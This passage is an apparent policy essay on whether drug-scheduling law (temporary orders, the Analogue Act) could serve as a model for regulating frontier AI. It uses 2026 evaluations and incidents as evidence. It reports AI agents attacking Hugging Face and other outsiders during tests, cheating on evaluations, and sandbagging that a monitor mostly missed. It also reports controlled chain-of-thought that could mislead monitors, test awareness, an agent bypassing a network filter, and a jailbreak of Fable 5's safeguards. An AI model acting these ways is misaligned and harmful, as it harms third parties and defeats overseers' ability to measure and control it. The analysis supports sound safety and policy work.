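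An agency could also look at the record of similar models, much as HHS considers whether a new drug resembles one that people already abuse. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. In a separate incident, AISI ran seven models through two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, and some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations.

OpenAI says Sol took two unsanctioned actions in those runs. AISI had turned on live internet access without telling the agents exactly how they could use it, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. The incident therefore counts against the models, but less than if they had broken a clear instruction.

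Astra does worse than Sol on controllability (factor 7). Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI told the models to follow arbitrary rules in that reasoning, such as alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can control its written reasoning this well could use it to mislead a monitor.

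For risk to the public (factor 6), OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system, but it did not publish a probability for any of them. Astra was already a precursor (factor 8) to something stronger, since OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions on August 28.

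Together, the findings would probably support listing Astra for its cyber capability. The case would rest more on the working attacks, which an outside expert could reproduce, than on any test score. The case for listing it on biological grounds is much weaker.

### How much do the scores depend on the test?

The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can determine whether the model crosses a threshold. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A law that banned systems scoring above 80% would ban Astra only with the second harness.

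An agent's measured capability also changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing it may use, AISI found. A score therefore describes what a model did with a particular amount of computing, and a criminal or a foreign government might use more. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

Cheating can distort a score even more. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed because METR counted runs in which the model cheated in different ways, and METR did not consider any of them robust. An agency's choice between respectable methods could therefore change the score more than twentyfold.

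Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of the tests. AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken to achieve the goal as cheating. For a safety regulator, a successful cheat may be the most important result, because the model has demonstrated a different skill while failing the test of the assigned one.

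A model's training data may also have included the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web-page code. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still easily outperformed Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

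Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. At the highest effort setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not "substantial evidence" about its alignment, meaning whether it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The DEA needs substantial evidence to schedule a drug, though Apollo was not using the phrase in its legal sense.

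AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The supply-chain results could therefore overstate the danger if Astra attacked only because it had judged that nobody would be hurt. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card. AISI also warned that other models had mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation before acting out of bounds, so a model's belief that it is in a test gives little assurance that it would behave safely in a real environment.

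A model might fail a test on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do so, its accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Sol made deliberate mistakes too, but the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to hide its abilities. No test has shown Astra doing this unprompted, but a regulator could not infer much from a low score alone.

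The agency would also have to choose which version of a model to test. AISI built a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to complete a second simulation. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. If the agency listed only the version it had tested, the entry would soon be outdated.

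These simulated networks are also easier to attack than most well-protected real ones because, as AISI points out, they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In its tests of Sol, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber requests so that it could see what the model could do without them.

A listing could cover a model's weights with or without safeguards. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI counted a model as potentially dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards. Drug law is more flexible, placing codeine by itself in Schedule II but cough medicine with a little codeine in Schedule V. An AI schedule could likewise put weights without safeguards in a strict category and a safeguarded version on the developer's own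 servers in a milder one. The milder category would make sense only while the developer kept control of the weights, because someone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

### Drug findings are uncertain too

A defender of AI scheduling could reply that drug agencies do not work with certainty either, as the marijuana dispute showed. Under the U.S. Code, the DEA has to show only a potential for abuse, without proving that abuse will happen or predicting how much. By that standard, an agency could still act even though Astra's score changes with the harness. It could publish both scores, explain which is closer to what a real attacker would achieve, and defend its judgment.

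The reply is persuasive for positive findings. A model that breaks into the current version of a browser has the ability to do so, whatever it scored elsewhere. The reply is less persuasive when an agency wants to conclude that a model is safe. A drug does not behave differently because a chemist is studying it, and laboratories can repeat the measurement until they agree. But a model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, it refused, the tester stopped too early or, in principle, it deliberately underperformed. An agency should therefore be more willing to list a model after a successful attack than to clear it after an unsuccessful one.

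The CSA's standard would still prevent some of the precautions that developers now take. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI based this view on expert opinion and a few days of test results, and did not say that Astra met the definition until September 1.

A company has a sensible reason to slow down when it cannot rule out that something is dangerous. But a court would probably reject a drug listing supported only by that uncertainty, because it is not substantial evidence of danger. Congress would have to decide whether an AI agency could act on the August judgment or had to wait for the September one.

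In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object that a general-purpose model's performance on benchmarks often has only a tenuous connection with what it does in practice. Unlike a general-purpose model, a program that predicts loan defaults has one job, so evaluators know what to measure, can cover the situations in which people will use it and can reproduce each other's results. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and impacts instead of the technical specification of models.

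Their criticism is strong against a listing based on general intelligence, because any set of puzzles is a questionable measure of it. It is weaker against a narrow finding about a dangerous skill. Whether a model can take over a fully updated browser is about as clear a question as whether a compound binds to opioid receptors. Their preferred alternative, a rule about uses, would also come too late if the harm were very large, because it leaves the system available until somebody misuses it.

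### Who would test, and who would decide?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious candidate for HHS's role. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes standards but does not regulate. According to AISI, its joint evaluation with CAISI in July 2026 found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capabilities. CAISI can test such a model without permission because the weights are public. To test closed American models, it has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Its test results do not bind other agencies the way HHS's scientific findings bind the DEA.

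No existing agency does for AI what the DEA does for drugs. Sanders and Casar's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could fill that role. Congress could instead use the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already administers export controls, but then the tester and the enforcer would answer to the same cabinet secretary. HHS can block the DEA partly because the DEA belongs to a different department. A secretary in charge of both bodies might override the tester's veto when it was inconvenient.

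The technical body would also supply more of the evidence than HHS does. There are no police seizures or users to count for an unreleased AI system, so almost all the evidence would come from tests.

Developers currently set the conditions under which outside testers work. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and it compared Astra with an older model because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring during long tasks. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A statute would have to give CAISI a right to the weights or to a fully working version of the model, including its reasoning, and enough time to test it. Otherwise a developer could weaken the evidence against its product by limiting access.

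CAISI would also need secure premises. Unlike drug samples, AI systems can act outside the laboratory, and AISI's own tests led to action against outsiders. By October 1, AISI had announced changes to the security of its test environment and acknowledged that work remained.

### The developers' own tiers

Developers already sort their models into tiers that at first glance resemble drug schedules. In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It rates a model Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help.

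Anthropic draws a similar line, with its CB-1 threshold covering known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 covering novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concludes that the model does not cross CB-2.

The tiers avoid one of the main defects of drug scheduling because they measure only danger, so a model does not move to a lower tier for being useful. A model also gets a separate tier for each danger, while a drug gets a single schedule. Astra is Critical for cyberattacks, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for improving AI systems, where it found the cause of 78.05% of real bugs from OpenAI's own research.

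A company can still sell a model that has been placed in a high tier. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on September 1 and began releasing it two days later. The rating requires safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. No outside body has to agree. A drug company with the same powers would choose the schedule for its own product, design the warehouse security and certify that it was adequate.

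Separate companies can also treat similar models differently. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results don't settle the dispute, since GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and the difference between that and Mythos Preview's six successes could easily be luck. A single agency would at least apply the same standard to both companies.

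An agency could borrow the developers' definitions, but not their thresholds, which change often. OpenAI has retired two older cyber tests because its models had become too good for the tests to be informative, and it is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests. An AI agency would need to replace its tests every year or so, and each change could start a dispute like the one over marijuana.

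### Does the system have an accepted use?

If Congress changed Schedule I's test from no accepted medical use to no accepted lawful use, no popular general-purpose model could meet it. OpenAI sells Astra to the public for coding, office work and other uses. Even the ability that makes Astra Critical has a lawful use. After the browser and operating-system trials, Astra wrote reports and fixes for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Schedule II is the closest match because it covers drugs whose accepted use can come with severe restrictions.

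OpenAI has voluntarily introduced something like those restrictions. It initially allowed only a small group of testers to do advanced cybersecurity work, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend that access to more people who defend computer systems. Everyone else gets a version that refuses more requests. The programme works a little like a prescription, except that OpenAI, as the manufacturer, decides who qualifies.

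The statute would also have to define "accepted", because the two tests used for marijuana would produce very different results for AI. Under HHS's approach, widespread experience by qualified users and credible evidence for at least one use might be enough, and Astra would easily qualify. Astra could fail the DEA's five-part test because its developer keeps its composition secret, it may answer the same question differently each time, and nobody has run controlled trials of most of its uses. A strict agency could conclude that Astra has no accepted use even though people all over the world use it every day, as the DEA did with marijuana.

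The usefulness criterion also rewards early release. A developer that released a model widely before anyone had tested it would soon have millions of satisfied customers to show the agency, while a competitor that held its model back for testing would have none. Under a Schedule I rule, the competitor's model would be easier to ban even if it was safer. Congress would remove this incentive if it separated the grading of danger from decisions about access.

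### A system that nobody has built

A model can be tested before its release. OpenAI formed its August judgment about Astra almost four weeks before the release, and an agency with a right of access could have done the same. Superintelligence is a harder case because no such system exists to test. It would automatically meet the Schedule I criterion of having no accepted use, but an agency could not measure what it does, study its history or show that it was unsafe under supervision.

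The agency could try to extrapolate from past trends. AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves doubles every few months. But in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cautions that this evidence does not show when AI will reach specific capability thresholds. An extrapolation could justify more testing. It would be a weak basis for a ban on its own, because it would describe a trend and not any particular system.

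Experts struggle to assess even systems one step ahead of current ones. To judge when a model becomes Critical in biology, OpenAI uses tests such as predicting which mutated versions of a human protein will remain active. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of the four thresholds and admits that setting them is difficult. These tests are stand-ins for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown, and nobody knows which stand-ins to use for superintelligence.

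Congress can avoid the problem because it does not have to make findings. It could name superintelligence in the statute's first list, as it named marijuana in 1970, and leave the agency to deal with the systems that lead up to it. Under the CSA (21 U.S.C. 811(e)), the Attorney General may schedule an immediate precursor of a listed drug without making the usual findings, because it is the last step before that drug. An AI agency with the same power could list a model by showing that it was one step away from a system Congress had already banned, without having to show that the model itself was catastrophic.

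An agency would still have to identify the step that turns a model into a superintelligent one. A chemist can draw the reaction that turns a precursor into a drug, but no researcher can yet say which model, with which further training, would become superintelligent. The CSA also forbids scheduling a substance solely because it is a precursor of a controlled precursor, so an agency bound by the same rule could not list every earlier model solely because it led to a listed one. To list those earlier models, the agency would need evidence about what each can already do.

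## How fast can a new drug be banned, and would that be fast enough for AI?

The DEA can ban a new drug about a month after giving notice, by issuing a temporary scheduling order. The order puts the drug in Schedule I on less evidence than ordinary scheduling requires and without HHS's agreement. A month may be too long for an AI system, and the kind of evidence the DEA uses in an emergency might not exist until after a disaster.

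### The emergency power

Ordinary scheduling is slow. The marijuana review took 19 months from President Biden's request to a proposed rule, and the Congressional Research Service cites it as a relatively quick case. Plaintiffs in a 2019 lawsuit calculated that petitions to reclassify a drug had taken about nine years on average. That average probably overstates how long the DEA needs to ban a new drug, because the DEA has little reason to hurry when an outsider asks it to loosen control of an old one.

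Congress created a faster route in the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984. Under 21 U.S.C. 811(h), the DEA may temporarily put a substance in Schedule I if this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The process has five steps:

1. The DEA publishes a notice of its intention and its grounds in the Federal Register, and also notifies HHS.
2. It waits at least 30 calendar days, a minimum that the DEA's own regulation repeats, as FindLaw (2025) shows. HHS may comment in the meantime, and the DEA must consider what it says.
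3. The DEA considers three of the usual eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health.
4. It issues the order, which lasts up to two years. The DEA can add a third year if it has started proceedings to control the drug permanently.
5. To keep the drug in a schedule after that, the DEA must complete an ordinary rulemaking, with an HHS evaluation and all the usual findings. The permanent rule then replaces the temporary order.

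HHS loses its veto in an emergency but regains it when the DEA wants a permanent rule. The DEA can use its emergency power only to place a drug in Schedule I, and it cannot use that power against a medicine that the FDA has approved. Nobody can ask a court to review an emergency order directly, but a defendant can still challenge it in a criminal trial, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

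Congress originally allowed these orders to last one year, with a possible six-month extension. It lengthened both periods in 2012, which suggests that 18 months had not been enough time to complete the ordinary process.

The DEA has made mistakes with this power. In 1985 it issued temporary orders against benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, two relatives of the opioid fentanyl. It let the orders expire in 1986 and eventually concluded that both compounds were "essentially inactive, with no evidence of abuse potential". The compounds stayed in the printed federal regulations until 2010, and by then some states had controlled them too. The expiry date limited the damage because the federal ban ended without anyone having to prove that the compounds were safe.

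### MDMA, kratom and isotonitazene

The DEA proposed in July 1984 to put MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I by the ordinary process. Some psychotherapists were using the drug with patients, and they and several researchers demanded a hearing. While that case was going on, the DEA used its new emergency power to ban the drug. It published the notice on May 31, 1985, and the ban took effect 31 days later, on July 1. The permanent rule followed in November 1986, more than two years after the first proposal. MDMA briefly left Schedule I after the 1987 appeals court ruling on accepted medical use, and the DEA put it back in March 1988.

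Prosecutors also lost some cases that relied on the emergency order, because courts found that the DEA had lacked the authority to issue it. Congress had given the emergency power to the Attorney General, who had delegated drug scheduling to the DEA in 1973, before that power existed. In *United States v. Spain* (1987), the Tenth Circuit held that the Attorney General had never delegated the emergency power to the DEA. The order was therefore invalid, and the court reversed an MDMA conviction that depended on it. The Ninth Circuit agreed about the delegation in *United States v. Emerson* the following year. Congress could avoid this problem in an AI statute by giving the emergency power directly to the agency that will use it.

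The 30-day wait leaves time for objections, as the kratom case shows. The DEA (2016) announced on August 30, 2016 that it would put the plant's active materials in Schedule I, and called kratom an "imminent hazard to public safety". The formal notice appeared the next day. Many members of the public objected, according to Justia's *Department of Justice October 13, 2016* (2016), and *DEA Backpedals on Plan to Outlaw Botanical Kratom* (Long, 2016) reported pressure from Congress. On October 13 the DEA withdrew the notice, a step that *Ut Oh … Not So Fast … DEA Withdraws Notice of Intent* (Palmer, 2016) described as "unprecedented in recent memory".

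The DEA then took public comments until December 1 and asked the FDA to speed up its scientific evaluation, as the Congressional Research Service's *DEA Scheduling Actions on Kratom* records. Without the notice period, the DEA would have banned kratom in August 2016, two years before HHS withdrew its own recommendation to ban it because good evidence was lacking. Defenders of the ban could reply that kratom has harmed people since then, but the protest gave the government time to learn that its evidence was weak.

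Isotonitazene is a nitazene, one of a family of synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl. American toxicologists began finding it in overdose cases in 2019. The DEA published its notice on June 18, 2020 and its order on August 20, 63 days later, about twice the legal minimum. Even more time passed between the first cases and the notice.

By then other nitazenes were emerging. The DEA issued a temporary order against seven of them on April 12, 2022. Two years later it had to extend the order for three of the seven because it had not finished scheduling them permanently.

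The DEA seems able to act about one to two months after it gives notice. DEA (2017) gave notice on December 29 of an order against a whole class of fentanyl relatives, and the agency issued the order 39 days later, in 2018. Cutting the 30-day wait would save at most a month, and would not shorten the time it takes to notice a new drug and collect evidence of harm.

### Running the clock on the Hugging Face attack

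The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Suppose that an AI agency with the DEA's emergency power had published a notice that same day.

| Day | Date | What happened, or could have happened |
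|---|---|---|
| −9 to −7 | July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| −4 | July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 0 | July 20 | OpenAI identifies its agents; the agency publishes its notice |
| 18 | August 7 | OpenAI says that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity |
| 29 | August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 30 | August 19 | The agency may issue its order |
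| 39 | August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 45 | September 3 | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |

The order would have come more than five weeks after the attack ended. The agency could not have helped Hugging Face even with no waiting period, because on July 16 nobody had publicly identified which system to ban. An emergency power must be paired with a duty to report incidents quickly, or the agency will have to wait for a developer to investigate itself.

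The order would still have come in time to affect Astra's release and the restart of the large training run. It could have covered both if the agency had written it broadly enough, but an order limited to the models that took part in the attack would have missed them.

OpenAI also acted before a 30-day notice would have run out. According to its *Path to Astra*, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it was preparing to deploy, and held back its largest planned run. It moved faster in September. An agent in a training run got past a network filter on September 20, and OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25 it had said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

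A company can respond this quickly because it already has the logs and the engineers, and can turn the system off itself. But OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when the danger had passed. An agency's order would matter most when a company did not want to stop or wanted to resume too early.

Thirty days is also long compared with the time between model releases. The law firm HSF Kramer notes reports of June 25 that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI began releasing the successor, Astra, ten weeks later. A 30-day notice period would take up almost half of that time. A two-year order against one model would last about ten times as long as the gap between those events, so it would still be in force long after most customers had moved to something else. By the time the agency secured a permanent rule, the model might no longer matter.

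### The government switches off Fable 5

The US government used export law to shut down two AI models at short notice in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with a letter to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

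Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the models were offline worldwide by midnight. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

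Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment a regulation would need. Commerce had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to all foreigners everywhere instead of to particular buyers.

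| | Temporary drug order | Fable 5 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | At least 30 days | About 90 minutes |
| Published reasons | Yes, in the notice | None; the letter was private and gave no details |
| Other agencies | HHS can comment | No interagency review |
| Who must obey | Everyone | One company |
| Legal basis | A power written for dangerous new drugs | Export rules written mainly for other purposes |

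The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that permits "interim controls" on emerging technology. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses Commerce meant, or why a rule about certain countries justified excluding the citizens of all the others.

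It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. The government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can distill a model by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Compiled software can also be reverse-engineered with enough effort, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly exclude it.

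On June 23, a legal technology company called Legion sued over the order. If a court accepted its argument, Commerce would have acted quickly under a power it did not have, much as the DEA did in the MDMA cases. Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory behind the order was at least plausible, but he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, presumably because existing law did not clearly cover it.

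The facts are also in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, less capable models found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration attack.

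Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, so outsiders can repeat the tests. The Commerce Department did not offer anything comparable. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such work, but did not say what the evaluation had found. If Anthropic is right, the order took almost no capability away from attackers, because they could have used any of the other models.

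Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for what Commerce did. If officials believed that a bypass had given foreigners access to dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to suspend access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. The suspension led to some improvements. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

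A drug-style notice published on June 12 would have allowed an order no earlier than July 12, eleven days after Fable 5 returned with its new filter. Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem during the notice period, and the ban would never have taken effect. Its customers would have kept their access, but so would anyone who had found the same bypass. That is clearly the better outcome for a minor flaw, but a month of warning would be indefensible if the flaw let ordinary criminals attack a power grid.

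The episode is good evidence that the government can switch off a model within hours when one American company runs it on its own servers, but poor evidence that officials can pick the right model in that time. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it believes this order was none of those things. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

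### Can an emergency power come before the harm?

The main objection to copying the DEA's emergency power for AI is that it depends on harm that has already happened. Two of its three factors concern a drug's record of abuse, and an unreleased AI system has no such record. The emergency process also omits pharmacology, the factor that an AI version would replace with measured capability. If an agency had applied the three factors literally to Astra in August, it would have had almost nothing to include in its notice.

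Drug regulators can wait for a record of abuse before banning a new drug, because it harms people one at a time. A superintelligent system might cause irreversible harm the first time it acted against people, so a ban on it has to work before any such record exists.

Congress could fix part of this by letting the agency act on test results. The emergency factors for AI would be what the system can do, whether its operators can control it, and how soon other people will get access. A planned release date would help show that a hazard was imminent. A temporary order could be based on a warning like OpenAI's August statement about Astra, while a permanent listing would need a firmer finding like the one in September.

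Test results alone would not solve the timing problem. If an agency had published a notice about Astra on the day of OpenAI's August warning, the 30-day wait would have ended on September 6, three days after the release began.

Dropping the notice period would solve this problem, but it would also take away the public's time to object. The public learned of a questionable ban on kratom during the notice period and stopped it. The Fable 5 letter gave the public no such chance, and hundreds of millions of people lost access over a flaw that may have been trivial. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every bypass.

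For models not yet on sale, one possible compromise is for the notice itself to forbid the developer to release the model or copy its weights to anyone else, while still allowing supervised testing. A mistaken notice would then delay a product by a few weeks, which would do far less harm than withdrawing one that people already depend on. The notice period could run during the government's new voluntary pre-release review. S&P Global reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2 sets up a scheme under which developers may show a model to the government up to 30 days before release.

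Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow this path, so the scheme is perhaps less voluntary than it sounds. It is also not sufficient, since the bypass that alarmed officials came to light only after Fable 5's release, even though Anthropic had given the government a preview.

For models already in use, the agency could issue a suspension order that takes effect immediately but lapses after 30 days unless the agency publishes its evidence and an independent technical body confirms it. This deadline is realistic because Commerce and Anthropic resolved their dispute in 18 days. An order this short would also give officials less opportunity to punish a company they disliked. That is a real concern, since the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated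 the Fable 5 order.

None of this is enough for superintelligence, because every version assumes that somebody can test the system safely first. Testing can itself lead to harm. METR's August investigation found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A much more capable system might do serious damage in its first evaluation, or earlier, during training. An emergency order would have to stop the training run, and the agency would have to justify it by predicting the danger from evidence about weaker predecessors. Some of those predictions will be wrong, but a mistaken pause of a few weeks is tolerable. OpenAI held back its own largest run this summer and then carried on. The agency would need a much better argument to stop a run for two years on the same evidence.

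### What can an order undo?

Fable 5 went offline in one evening because, as Rozenshtein points out, the weights of such a model never leave the company's servers. Customers use the model over the internet, so Anthropic only had to stop responding to their requests.

If the weights had been open, the letter would have achieved much less. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only with physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track by serial number. A downloaded file has no such chokepoint. Thousands of people could have copied the weights in the three days between Fable 5's release and the order, and Commerce would have had no list of them.

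A drug ban also leaves existing stocks in people's hands, but users consume them, and then somebody has to make and smuggle more. A model's weights are not used up, so one surviving copy can supply everyone who wants one, including people in countries that ignore American orders.

An order could still have some effect after that. American cloud companies would stop running the model for customers, businesses would remove it from their products, and the developer would stop publishing improved versions. Large models need expensive hardware, so an order that removed them from commercial data centres would put them out of reach of many casual users. It would have much less effect on a foreign government or a criminal group with its own hardware.

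Some effects would remain even if every copy of the model disappeared. An attacker who had used it to find a flaw in a bank's software would still know about the flaw. A rival that had trained its own model on the banned model's answers would keep that model. The original order would not cover either problem, though the agency could ask the bank to repair its software or start a new case against the rival.

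The 30-day notice is therefore most dangerous for open weights. After the DEA announces a ban, people can stock up on only a limited supply of the drug, but anyone could make a permanent copy of a downloadable model before a ban took effect. An AI agency would need to act before the developer published the weights, and a statute could require developers to report plans to publish early enough for the agency to object.

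## How does the Analogue Act reach drugs that are not on any list?

Even an emergency order bans only the drugs that the DEA has named or described in it. But under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 (the Analogue Act), a new compound that closely resembles a listed drug can be illegal on the day a chemist first makes it, before any agency has heard of it. A jury has to decide afterwards whether the resemblance was close enough.

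Congress passed the Analogue Act after the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in 1985 that the police were always one step behind chemists who altered listed drugs, according to *United States v. Forbes* (Babcock, 1992), a ruling by a federal trial judge in Colorado.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The Act added a definition and a rule to the CSA. The definition, in 21 U.S.C. 802(32), has three clauses:

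1. The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
2. It has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect that is substantially similar to, or greater than, the effect of a drug in Schedule I or II.
3. The person charged claims that it has such an effect, or intends it to, whatever it really does.

Section 813 requires courts to treat an analogue as a Schedule I drug to the extent that it is meant for human consumption. Cocaine is in Schedule II, so the law treats an analogue of cocaine more strictly than cocaine itself. Resembling a drug in Schedules III to V does not make a substance an analogue.

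The human-consumption requirement protects ordinary commerce, because many industrial chemicals resemble drugs. Sellers tried to exploit it by printing "not for human consumption" on their packets. Congress responded in 2018 by listing factors that courts may consider, now in the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*. They include how the seller marketed the product, whether it works for its advertised purpose, how its price compares with that of the product it is sold as, and whether the defendant knew or should have known that people would swallow, inhale or inject it. A label alone is no longer enough to show that a product was not meant for human consumption.

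A case from before the 2018 change gives examples of such evidence. *United States v. Galecki* (Collins, 2023), a Ninth Circuit opinion, describes Zencense, a Florida company that sold XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid (a laboratory-made drug that produces a marijuana-like high), as "potpourri". Zencense forbade its staff to talk about "flavors". In a sales script, it instructed them to ask each shop whether it sold pipes and to cross the shop off the list if it didn't. One variety was called "DefCon 5 Total Annihilation", and the product cost more than 90 times as much as real potpourri.

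The definition excludes drugs already on the schedules, FDA-approved medicines, and experimental drugs being tested in people with the FDA's permission. Chemicals on the CSA's separate lists of drug ingredients can still be analogues if somebody sells them for people to take.

### Structure and effect, or either one?

Congress put "or" before the third clause and no "and" after the first, so a literal reading would make a substance an analogue if it met any one of the three. The government argued for this reading in *Forbes*.

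Judge Babcock held that prosecutors must prove a similar structure and also either a similar effect or a claimed or intended one. He thought it would be absurd to treat alcohol and caffeine as analogues because of their effects alone, or powdered sugar as one because somebody sold it as cocaine. The House version of the bill had used the word "and" to make similar structure a requirement, and the House committee had explained that coffee would not be covered because its chemistry is unlike that of any controlled drug. Congress dropped the "and" from the final text without explaining why.

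Most courts now agree with the two-part reading. Collins cited decisions from five other federal appeals courts, but did not have to settle the question himself because the government accepted that reading. The Supreme Court left the question open for the same reason in 2015.

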